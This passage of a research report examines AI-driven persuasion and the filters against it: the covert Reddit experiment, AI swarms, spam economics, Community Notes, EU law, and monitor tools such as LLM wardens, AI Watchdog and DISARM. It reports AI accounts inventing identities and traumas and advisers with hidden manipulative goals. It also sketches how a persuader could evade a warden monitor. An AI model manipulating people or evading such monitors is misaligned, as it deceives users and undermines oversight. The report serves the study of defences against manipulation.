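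A persuader can find such versions by trying many and keeping the ones that work. Schroeder and colleagues expect that AI agents with enough feedback could run millions of small experiments and spread the most effective versions at machine speed.

Testing versions of a message on people requires an audience. To tell a version that 1.2% of people click from one that 1% click, a persuader would normally have to show each to about 43,000 people. A million such tests would take 85 billion views. Larger differences can be detected with far fewer people, and about 2,300 per version is enough to tell 2% from 1%. But clicks show only that a message got attention, and measuring whether it changed minds usually requires a survey.

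Persuaders can do some of their testing on AI, which uses up no human attention. In a covert experiment on Reddit, researchers had language models write 16 replies to each post and used a model as a judge to pick the one they published. This works only as well as the judge predicts human reactions.

### Hiding the signs of AI and advertising

Some people try to protect themselves by ignoring anything that sounds like AI or a sales pitch. This gives persuaders a reason to remove those signs. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that people preferred AI-made advertisements to human-made ones by 18 percentage points, and that preference for the AI-made ones was 21 points lower when people recognized them as AI-made. The AI had no advantage in advertisements that pressed people to act before an offer ran out. The paper suggests that this familiar tactic puts people on guard, so a persuader would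 do better to leave it out.

Disguising an AI as human can make it less persuasive. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made their AI write short replies at human speed, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it persuaded them less.

Participants in those experiments were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Trying to spot lies while reading is therefore a very weak filter, even before anyone adapts to it.

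### The covert experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. For some replies, another model first guessed the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

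Publicly reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. OpenAI's contractors rated similar arguments by GPT-4o and placed it at about the 78th percentile. Because the first figure reflects changed minds and the second reflects rated quality, the gap does not show how much the disguise and the tailoring contributed.

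In *How Far Did They Go?*, Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed analyzed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts.

| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the other person | 93% |
| Cited outside sources | 75% |
| Agreed with or conceded something | 73% |
| Claimed personal experience | 65% |
| Referred to the other person's identity | 46% |
| Claimed an identity of its own | 43% |
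| Claimed formal credentials | 4% |

The accounts' claims of personal experience were invented, since a language model has no life to draw on. According to Linch, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They took advantage of the usually sensible habit, which many people have, of giving extra weight to those who have lived through what they describe.

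Earlier studies of the forum found that most human replies make no claim to authority. However, Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human ones from the same discussions, and they counted tactics without testing which ones changed minds. They used a language model to do the counting, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human checkers on the hardest category, signs of biased reasoning.

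The Zurich researchers told the forum's moderators only after the study had ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the forum banned undisclosed AI, and that the accounts had profiled them and faked traumatic experiences. The researchers had also told at least some of the models to disregard ethical concerns. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning. Some users doubted the science, since the researchers could not be sure they were persuading people rather than bots.

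Linch agrees that the study was unethical, but thinks this makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for harm won't follow research ethics either. The study was less realistic in another way, because members of r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them, so the accounts never had to reach people who had decided not to listen.

### Swarms and false majorities

One operator with many AI-run accounts can make an opinion look popular. Schroeder and colleagues call a group of AI agents a malicious swarm if the agents have lasting identities and memories, coordinate toward a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Older bot networks often posted the same text at the same time. Swarm members can differ in tone, opinions and posting hours, so looking for copied messages no longer exposes them.

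Swarms make the common habit of checking what other people think unreliable. Suppose a reader has no opinion on a yes-or-no question and believes that each commenter is right 60% of the time. If ten independent commenters agree, the reader should be 98% confident in their answer. If one operator runs all ten accounts, together they should count for no more than a single commenter, so the reader should be at most 60% confident.

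A reader who suspects a swarm of bots can discount every apparent majority, but will then discount real ones too. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that people will accuse real users of being bots to discredit them.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, an October 2026 paper on Africa, reports that the components of swarms, such as memory, planning and consistent personas, are already emerging. But nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

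### Finding the easiest people to persuade

A persuader who knows whom to approach needs fewer messages. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults talked with a language model once a week for four weeks. People who trusted AI more, were more agreeable or outgoing, or enjoyed thinking hard reported changing their opinions more. Data on participants' backgrounds, psychology and engagement explained about a third of the variation in these reports.

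A campaign would rarely have such data. The study also relied on people's own estimates of how much they had changed, and those who trust AI may be more willing to say it influenced them. Not everyone who changes their mind has a weak filter, since people who enjoy thinking may be responding to good reasons.

Without such data, susceptible people are hard to pick out. In a small pilot for *Winning Arguments* (2016), an earlier study of r/ChangeMyView, people who read pairs of posts did no better than chance at guessing which author was open to persuasion. Tailoring the argument may not help much either. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which highly customized messages worked no better than one basic argument. A personal detail could still get someone to open a message, even if it doesn't make the argument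 more convincing.

At high volume, a persuader can find the most receptive people more simply, by writing to a million people and continuing only with those who answer.

Sending more messages also raises the chance that one reaches a careful person at a bad moment. If a filter stops 99.9% of scam messages, someone who is sent 1,000 of them still has a 63% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

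### Does repetition add up?

The harm from a message that gets through depends partly on how long its effect lasts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, an effect that could be due to chance. In the separate experiment on charity, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

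A persuader who can come back may be able to renew the effect. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of any change survives until the next one, roughly as in the earlier British experiments. The total change just after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and it would level off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 16.7. Talking more often would raise that limit, as long as each conversation worked as well as the first.

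A second message probably would not persuade as much as the first. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) describe one study in which a second partisan editorial added less than the first, and another in which repetition added nothing. In their own experiments, the effect of a short article or video lasted up to a week. They also tried to measure whether a second article about legalizing marijuana added to the effect of the first. They started with 7,393 people but concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistically large number.

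Repetition can backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. People with an unfavorable view of scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and hard to follow, and became less likely to support action, while those with a favorable view found them easier to read and became more supportive.

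A single lapse in filtering therefore usually does limited damage to someone's opinions, provided they then block the sender or unsubscribe. But the fading of a message's effect doesn't protect them if they vote or send money the next day.

### Companions and long relationships

People often let messages from friends through their filters. A persuader can exploit this by befriending someone first and asking for something later. Before the request, the person may welcome every message, so a filter that checks each message separately has nothing to block.

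People open AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, because they want to talk, whereas campaign chatbots get a reply from only 1–2% of the people they contact. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that humanlike AI systems might form ongoing relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result. Cost is not a major obstacle, since talking to someone every day for a year would cost about $18 at the 5 cents of computing per conversation that Chen and colleagues measured.

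Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that all the persuaders in their experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. Their results may therefore understate how persuasive a trusted AI could be. But AI's lead over human strangers may not hold against the friends and doctors people already trust, who can talk them out of what a chatbot has said.

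The Italian study comes closer to a relationship, because each participant talked to the same model about the same topic for four weeks. People's convictions changed little. However, the researchers had told the model to point out fallacies in their arguments and keep them on topic, and had given participants prompts for challenging it (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026, *Talk2AI*). Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations, and those who disliked talking to an AI may have been more likely to drop out.

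Kalla's eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion also found little effect, but it used a general assistant. Neither study tested how people respond when a chatbot they have confided in for a year recommends a candidate or an investment. Researchers could hardly test this realistically without encouraging people to become attached to a chatbot and then exploiting the attachment, which would raise the same ethical problem as the Reddit experiment.

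### Which personal filters last

Some filters take more work for a persuader to defeat than others. The ranking below is based on how each filter works, because the experiments were too short to measure any decline in effectiveness over years.

| Personal filter | How a persuader gets past it | How fast it degrades |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI style or copied text | Varies the wording | Fast |
| Trusting what most commenters think | Runs more accounts | Fast |
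| Checking each message | Sends more than anyone can check | Fast |
| Recognizing manipulative techniques | Presents selected facts calmly | Fairly fast |
| Limiting time online | Wins a larger share of the time left | Slowly |
| Reading only chosen sources | Buys, infiltrates or imitates a source | Slowly |
| Hearing out only people one knows | Impersonates or befriends someone | Slowly |

The filters that degrade quickly either rely on message features that a persuader controls or require people to spend time on every message. AI lets persuaders change those features and write more messages with little effort, which is also why ad blindness fails.

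Filters based on a short list of sources last longer because volume hardly affects them. Suppose 90% of the messages someone wants come from 50 people and publications. If they ignore everyone else, they lose 10% of their wanted messages whether strangers send 100 unwanted ones or 10,000. A persuader has to reach them through one of the 50, which takes time, money or a convincing imitation, and has to do it again for people with different lists. AI also makes imitation and friendship easier, so these filters will not last forever. An AI companion on the list is already a possible persuader.

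A short list also excludes honest strangers. Schroeder and colleagues expect people in flooded feeds to rely on fame, follower counts and verification badges, so celebrities and large brands will get attention while ordinary people go unheard. Some people cannot use such a list at all. Journalists need tips from sources they have never met, and shopkeepers have to open email from new customers.

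## Filters that people share

A shopkeeper who has to open email from strangers never sees most of the junk, because her email provider removes it first. The provider can protect her better than she could protect herself. Suppose someone sends the same scam to a million people, one reader in a thousand reports it, and the provider blocks any message with 50 reports. About 50,000 people read the scam before the provider blocks it, and the other 950,000 never see it, including those who would have fallen for it.

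The provider can also average the suspicions of many people. If n people make independent errors, averaging raises discrimination from d′ to d′ × √n. Averaging 20 people with a d′ of 0.66, like the confident participants described earlier, would give a d′ of about 3, enough to cope with a tenfold increase in unwanted messages. The real gain would be smaller, because a clever scam fools many people in the same way.

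Sharing a filter also spreads its cost. If a filter costs $10 million a year to run and has 100 million users, each user's share is 10 cents a year. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, describes an anti-spam industry worth billions of dollars, which no individual could pay for alone.

### How email filters decide

A classic way to detect spam is naive Bayes, which compares how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail. The table gives some invented frequencies.

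| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of wanted mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| prize | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| lunch | 0.5% | 4% | 1/8 |

For a message of two words, the filter calculates:

odds of spam = prior odds × ratio for first word × ratio for second word

If half of all mail is spam, the prior odds are 1 to 1. The odds that the message "free prize" is spam are then 6 × 20 = 120 to 1, or a 99.2% probability. For "free lunch", the odds are 6 × 1/8 = 0.75 to 1, or 43%. A filter that blocks everything above 95% stops the first message and delivers the second.

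The method is naive because it treats words as independent evidence. Spam that contains "free" often contains "prize" too, so the second word adds less evidence than the formula assumes. Spammers can also evade the filter by adding harmless words. "Free prize lunch" has odds of 15 to 1 of being spam, a probability of about 94%, and gets through.

A language model can write a sales pitch with no suspicious words, so providers also examine the sender. They check blacklists of computers that have sent spam, which are often compiled by monitoring bait addresses that no honest sender would write to. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) checked 40,864 hijacked computers against one such list and found that 81% appeared on it at some point. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam. Half of the rest were added within an hour and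 a half.

A sender's reputation is useful only if others can't impersonate the sender, which is why email has authentication. With SPF, the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that shows which domain signed a message and whether anyone has altered it since. DMARC lets the owner tell other providers what to do with mail that fails these checks. Together they make it hard to forge a bank's exact address, but a scammer can still register a similar domain and authenticate mail from it. New senders have no reputation yet, so a provider strict enough to keep out new scammers also blocks honest newcomers.

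### One sale per 12 million emails

Kanich and colleagues also measured how often spam succeeds. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, by running some of the machines that relayed its commands. In some of Storm's spam, they replaced the links with links to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy, then counted how many people visited and how many tried to buy.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
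|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails accepted by a mail server | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy emails into the inbox, Yahoo let in about 2, and Hotmail let in none. Many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective filter, and their users may have accounted for much of the response.

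The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. Hiring someone to send spam cost nearly $80 per million, so a pharmacy paying that price would have lost money. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, at little extra cost per email. From the roughly 1.5% of the network they studied, the researchers estimated that the whole campaign could earn $3.5 million a year. The estimate is rough because it rests on 28 sales in 26 days.

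Spam persisted because sending more cost so little. If a better filter halves the response rate, a spammer can make up the loss by sending twice as much. However, Kanich and colleagues thought spammers' profits were thin enough for new defenses to hurt them. A government that wants to influence an election is under less financial pressure, because its messages don't have to make money.

### A refundable payment for attention

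*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes an "attention bond", an amount of money, set by the recipient, that an unknown sender must put at stake to deliver a first message. The recipient returns the money if the message is welcome and can keep it otherwise.

The scheme uses the sender's own knowledge of whether the message is worth reading, which a spam filter lacks. Someone writing to an old friend from a new address expects to get the bond back, while a spammer expects to lose nearly every bond. Storm's pharmacy spam earned $7.86 per million emails. A bond of a tenth of a cent would have made it unprofitable even if only one recipient in a hundred kept the money, since that would cost $10 per million.

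In an earlier paper, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash argue that bonds can sometimes serve recipients better than a free filter that never makes mistakes. A perfect filter blocks every message that slightly annoys the recipient, however much the sender values it. With a bond, the sender can compensate the recipient, and both gain. In Joseph and Thevaranjan's model (*Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam*, 2008), refundable bonds led to higher profits for marketers and fewer unwanted messages than ordinary postage did.

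The bond would have to be much larger to stop political persuaders. If 1.7% of voters reply to a campaign's AI and it persuades 5% of those who reply, the campaign must send about 1,180 texts to persuade one voter. A bond of a tenth of a cent per text, kept by every recipient, would add only $1.18 to the cost of persuading each voter. A 10-cent bond would add $118, which is more than the highest estimate for YouTube advertisements, but it would also deter honest senders with little money.

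Recipients could abuse the scheme too, for instance by posting fake job offers and keeping the applicants' bonds. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* objected that the system would cost billions of dollars to build and be a constant source of fraud. Email providers have not adopted it widely.

### Ranking and moderation

Social media platforms decide how prominently to show each post as well as whether to allow it. Their ranking software uses the posts themselves and records of what people have watched, liked, shared and hidden. A typical system predicts how likely a user is to react in various ways and adds up the results:

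score = sum of (chance of each reaction × weight of that reaction)

Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. If 10% of viewers would like a calm explanation and 1% would reply to it, it scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If 4% would like a provocative post and 8% would reply, that post scores 0.04 + 0.8 = 0.84 and ranks higher, even if most of the replies are angry. But if 3% of viewers would also hide the provocative post and the platform subtracts 25 points for each hide, its score falls to 0.09 and the explanation ranks higher. The same software can therefore help or hinder a persuader, depending on the weights its owner chooses.

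Moderation removes posts that break a platform's rules. It is difficult because most posts are legitimate. If 100 million posts a day include 100,000 manipulative ones, and software catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it removes 90,000 manipulative posts and 999,000 legitimate ones. To cut the false alarms to about 10,000 with software that is no better at telling the two apart, the platform would have to accept catching only 46% of the manipulative posts. Platforms can reduce the damage from these errors by showing doubtful posts to fewer people or having a person review them.

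Rules also miss harmful posts that don't break them, such as the unflagged vaccine stories on Facebook.

### Community Notes

The social network X has a system called Community Notes, which adds context to misleading posts without removing them. Volunteers write short notes and rate each other's. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

The software infers people's viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. It explains each rating roughly as follows:

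rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for support that comes mainly from one side. The remainder is the note's helpfulness, and publication depends on it. In this simplified example, 90 raters belong to one side and 10 to the other.

| Note | Helpful votes, larger side | Helpful votes, smaller side | Share of all votes | Average of the two sides |
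|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| Widely accepted | 80% | 70% | 79% | 75% |

A simple vote would favor the partisan note, but requiring both sides to agree favors the other one. This requirement makes it harder for the larger side to impose its opinions. But if one side rejects a well-established fact, a correct note about it may never appear.

According to research cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), only about 11.5% of proposed notes gain enough agreement for publication, and the most active tenth of contributors write about 58% of all notes. Some of the unpublished notes were presumably wrong or unnecessary, so these figures don't show how many misleading posts the system misses.

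Notes that do appear cut sharing by about half, according to findings cited in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), with smaller declines in replies and views. Users often retract posts that receive a note. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) reports that field studies found less reposting on both sides of politics. But according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), people whose posts receive a note often gain followers, especially if they had few before.

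The main weakness is delay. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The first note typically took 10.4 hours to appear. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9% of the notes, and when they did reach one, it typically took another 7.2 hours. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that ordinary replies correcting a post tend to arrive before the first note.

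This delay could explain why one analysis cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* found no significant drop in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced notes everywhere. Suppose a post gets 80% of its shares before its note appears, and the note halves the rest. The note then prevents only 10% of the post's total shares. If one misleading post in ten gets a note, sharing of misleading posts falls by about 1% overall, which is hard to detect. X has begun to use AI to write notes faster, which a later section discusses.

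### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Votes, reports and ratings lose their value if one operator controls thousands of accounts. Proof of personhood is meant to prevent this by limiting each person to one account, or by marking which accounts have a real person behind them.

To get such proof, people show an issuer an identity document, have their face or eyes scanned, or find others to vouch for them. The company World, for example, scans people's irises. The issuer checks that the person has not enrolled before, then gives them a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, the person can prove to a forum that they hold a credential without revealing their name. The forum sees a code that stays the same each time the person returns, so it can enforce a ban. Other sites see different codes, so the forum cannot use its code to track the person elsewhere.

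The system wrongly excludes people who have no documents or are afraid to hand over a scan, such as dissidents who do not trust the issuer. It also admits people who rent out their credentials. If each credential cost $20, a swarm of 10,000 accounts would cost $200,000, which might deter a small group but not a government. At that price, the 33 accounts in the covert Reddit experiment whose comments researchers later analyzed would have cost only $660. Verified people can also post whatever an AI writes for them, so the proof limits how many accounts a persuader can use but does not show who is speaking honestly.

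### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
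3. These substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines for violating the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban doesn't require intent, so it can apply to a system that learned to manipulate people during training. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, ordinary personalized advertising, or AI companions that keep people engaged, as long as the companions are not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

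The ban therefore applies more readily to fraud than to political persuasion. An AI that changes a voter's view on taxes has probably not caused significant harm in the legal sense, even if it used misleading facts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* suggests that profiling people for political targeting might affect them significantly without causing significant harm.

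The AI Act's transparency duties cover more systems but require less of them. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Companies that make generative AI must also mark its output in a machine-readable form. Those who use AI must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed or taken editorial control of.

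The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, changed little here. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* explains that it only gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. That date has now passed. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

Labels saying that a message comes from AI may do little to protect readers, since they did not reduce persuasion in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. The machine-readable marks could be more useful, because an email provider or browser could filter by them before anyone reads the message. Honest companies will add these marks, but covert operations will try to remove them, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a person wrote the message. A campaign can also avoid disclosing its AI-written articles by having an editor review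 them.

The EU has separate rules for political advertising, which have applied in full since 10 October 2025. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* says that political advertisements must carry a label and show who paid for them, what they cost and whether the advertiser used targeting. The rules cover any medium and apply to sponsors outside the EU, according to Osborne Clarke (2025), so they would probably cover a campaign's paid AI text messages.

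Meta considered the requirements unworkable and stopped showing political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU, as it announced in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). As a result, even a candidate who would have disclosed everything can no longer advertise on Facebook there. Ordinary political posts continue, so someone with a thousand fake accounts can still post political messages.

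### Free speech and the choice of filter

Critics of central filtering argue that nobody should have the power to decide which opinions millions of people see. A shared filter's mistakes also affect everyone who uses it at once. Suppose a million people each have their own filter, and each filter wrongly stops 5% of honest messages at random. Each honest message still reaches about 950,000 people. If everyone shares one filter with the same error rate, one honest message in twenty reaches nobody, and readers can't easily discover what they are missing.

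This is a strong objection to removing opinions, because people who judge political claims can be wrong or biased, and governments may pressure them. It is a weaker objection to blocking a forged bank address. Community Notes avoids much of the problem by leaving the original post in place. Platforms also cannot avoid filtering entirely. Even a feed that shows the newest posts first favors whoever posts most often, and AI persuaders can post more than anyone.

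In 2020, a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed letting users choose among independent ranking services, which it called middleware. The platform would still store the posts, but a newspaper, a church or a university could rank them for users who chose its service. One service might rank posts by how well they bridge political divides, and another might hide accounts without proof of personhood. The social network Bluesky already offers feeds and moderation labels made by outsiders.

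A bad ranking would then affect only the users who chose that service, and they could leave it without losing their friends on the platform. But people may choose a service that agrees with them, just as they preferred sycophantic chatbots. Many others would keep the default, as eyeo says most of its ad-blocking users do, so whoever sets that default would still decide what most people see. An outside service might also need to read posts that users shared only with friends.

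Small ranking services would have less evidence than a platform that serves everyone, so they would be worse at detecting coordinated accounts. Platforms could still detect those accounts and block scams themselves, and let users choose who ranks the political posts that remain.

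## AI assistants that screen messages for their users

A ranking service serves many users, but an AI assistant could screen messages for one person, following that person's instructions. It could also keep pace with an AI persuader, which no human reader can. A person needs minutes to read and check one of the long AI replies that beat elite debaters, while the assistant can read it almost instantly.

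An assistant that screens messages for its user could work in three ways. Suppose a campaign's AI texts a voter about taxes. The voter's assistant could delete the text before the voter sees it. It could let the voter read everything and add private notes during the conversation, such as "this leaves out who would pay more". Or it could summarize the text in a line or two, so that the voter never reads the original.

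### Screening before the user looks

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested screening posts on X before users saw them, during the 2024 American election campaign. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model looked for political posts hostile to opponents or to democracy. For one group, the system moved these posts far down the feed for a week.

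Participants saw 91% fewer of the hostile posts than a control group did. Their feelings toward the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, with a margin of error of almost 2 degrees. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts, and feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees.

Across both experiments, 74% of the 1,256 participants said they noticed no effect on their use of X. Screening of this kind therefore doesn't tire people with warnings, but they would be unlikely to notice if it made mistakes or favored one side. The experiments targeted hostile posts, so posts from a polite AI persuader would have passed.

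### A second AI that advises the user

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested comments sent to users during a conversation with an AI. Each of 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser, which had a hidden goal in two of them, chosen at random. Some participants also had a "warden", a second language model that read the conversation and could send them a private note after each of the adviser's messages. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser and could not block messages or read the adviser's private reasoning.

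| Decision | Manipulative adviser's goal | Drop in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Which fund to invest in | A worse fund with a high broker fee | 45 points |
| What files a coding assistant may open | The user's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Which plan to pitch to a board | A bold plan that the data suggest may pay less | 38 points |
| Whom to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points |

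Manipulative advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. But the warden also made people warier of honest advisers, whose success rate in guiding them to the right decision fell by 8.6 points. If the groups were about equal in size, each made roughly 120 decisions with manipulative advisers and 120 with honest ones. The margin of error for the 35-point drop is then about 12 points, so the warden clearly reduced manipulation, but the size of its effect on honest advisers is much less certain.

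The warden helped least with hiring, where the drop could be due to chance. It also raised false alarms there, flagging ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. A website project plainly doesn't require access to all of someone's files, and anyone can calculate a fund's expected return, but reasonable people can disagree about a job candidate. If this is why the warden did worst on hiring, it would probably do poorly on political arguments too.

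In the investment task, the warden sometimes described an honest broker's focus on expected returns as manipulative, and reinforced some people's worry about the worst case. Other false alarms did little harm. For example, when an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder, participants with a warden typically offered to upload specific files instead.

Whether a warden is worth having depends on how many advisers are manipulative. If their share is m, then for every 100 decisions:

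bad decisions prevented = 35.0 × m

good decisions lost = 8.6 × (1 − m)

If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, a warden that watches every conversation is worthwhile only when at least about a fifth of advisers are manipulative. If only 1% of advisers are manipulative, the warden prevents 0.35 bad decisions and spoils 8.5 good ones. Being manipulated would then have to do about 24 times as much harm as missing good advice for the warden to be worthwhile, which is plausible when someone's life savings are at stake but not when they are choosing a restaurant.

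### Weak models guarding against strong ones

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios, with language models in place of the human participants. Their main comparison used the most capable model in each of seven model families as the manipulator and the least capable as its target.

| Warden | Manipulator's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Same model as the target | 13.5% |
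| Mid-level model | 12.8% |
| Same model as the manipulator | 10.8% |

A model that gave in to manipulation about a third of the time could still warn another copy of itself against it. This is encouraging, because people may have to rely on assistants weaker than the persuaders they face. Notes that explained the problem also worked much better than a fixed warning of risk. However, the simulated targets followed the warden's advice more closely than people did, and honest advisers did 14.8 points worse in the simulations when a warden was present.

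The experiment with people was small, and the decisions were staged, so nobody risked their own savings or files. The manipulators may also have been easy to defend against. The instructions that Wachowiak and colleagues published for them don't mention a warden, so the manipulators probably didn't plan to get around one.

A persuader that expected a warden could avoid the appeals to guilt and false urgency that the warden had instructions to look for, and rely instead on carefully selected facts. It could also tell the user early on that security software objects to every unusual investment. When the warden then objected, the persuader would seem to have been right, like the cult leader in Nguyen's example who predicts that outsiders will disagree.

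### A barking dog and labeled tactics

AI Watchdog places an animated dog beside a chat window. The dog watches the conversation and barks when a language model detects manipulation in the chatbot's latest message. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on 150 people who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate participants at ten points, for instance by flattering them or praising one hotel far more than another.

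The control group followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions, while people who got warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%. On one choice, half of the control group picked a hotel with a higher price and lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings. People who had to write a reply to each warning before continuing followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from the control group or the group with dismissible warnings. Two other groups got no live warnings but read a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Both followed about 60%, and their difference from the control group could also be due to chance.

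Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten. The dismissible warnings changed people's choices without making them noticeably more likely to flag a message. People may be able to resist manipulation without identifying it. Or they may have become reluctant to follow any suggestion. The study can't rule this out because it does not report how often they followed honest ones.

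DISARM puts its warnings inside the chat. After the third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags under suspect replies label the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users can open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary tracks the whole conversation.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested the DISARM interface on 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%.

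Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic it would use, and DISARM read this plan. A real product would not have the plan and would need to detect the tactic from the text. The researchers had tried this with a language model, but its judgments hardly agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

AI Watchdog also received only the text, and it matched the researchers' script on about 80% of messages. But its chatbot was often blatant and had instructions to claim physical memories, such as the smell of bread. Smith and colleagues had made their chatbot subtler after early testers saw through it. Skilled persuaders will probably be harder for monitors to detect than most chatbots in these experiments.

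| System | What the user sees | Participants | Result without it | Result with it | Tested with honest advisers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warden | Private written advice | 120 | 65.4% of hidden goals achieved | 30.4% | Yes |
| AI Watchdog | Barking dog and a dismissable question | 150, in five groups | 71.7% of manipulative suggestions followed | 53.7% | No |
| DISARM | Tags, explanations and a summary | 488 | Beliefs moved 15.3 points | 3.3 points | No |

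The percentages and points measure different things, so the table can't show which system works best. A system that made people distrust every chatbot would also do well in the AI Watchdog and DISARM experiments. The warden experiment is the most useful of the three for judging whether to adopt such a system, because only it measured what users lose. Only the AI Watchdog experiment compared live warnings with a briefing before the conversation, and the difference in results could be due to chance. The comparison matters because a briefing, like the short warning that Orchinik and Rand tested, needs no access to what people write.

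### Reading only the summary

A summary cuts flattery, urgency and length, and a persuader that never hears from the user can't adapt to their objections. But shortening alone gives limited protection, since the AI that debated in short replies kept most of its persuasive effect. A faithful summary would also keep the facts and figures that AI persuaders rely on most.

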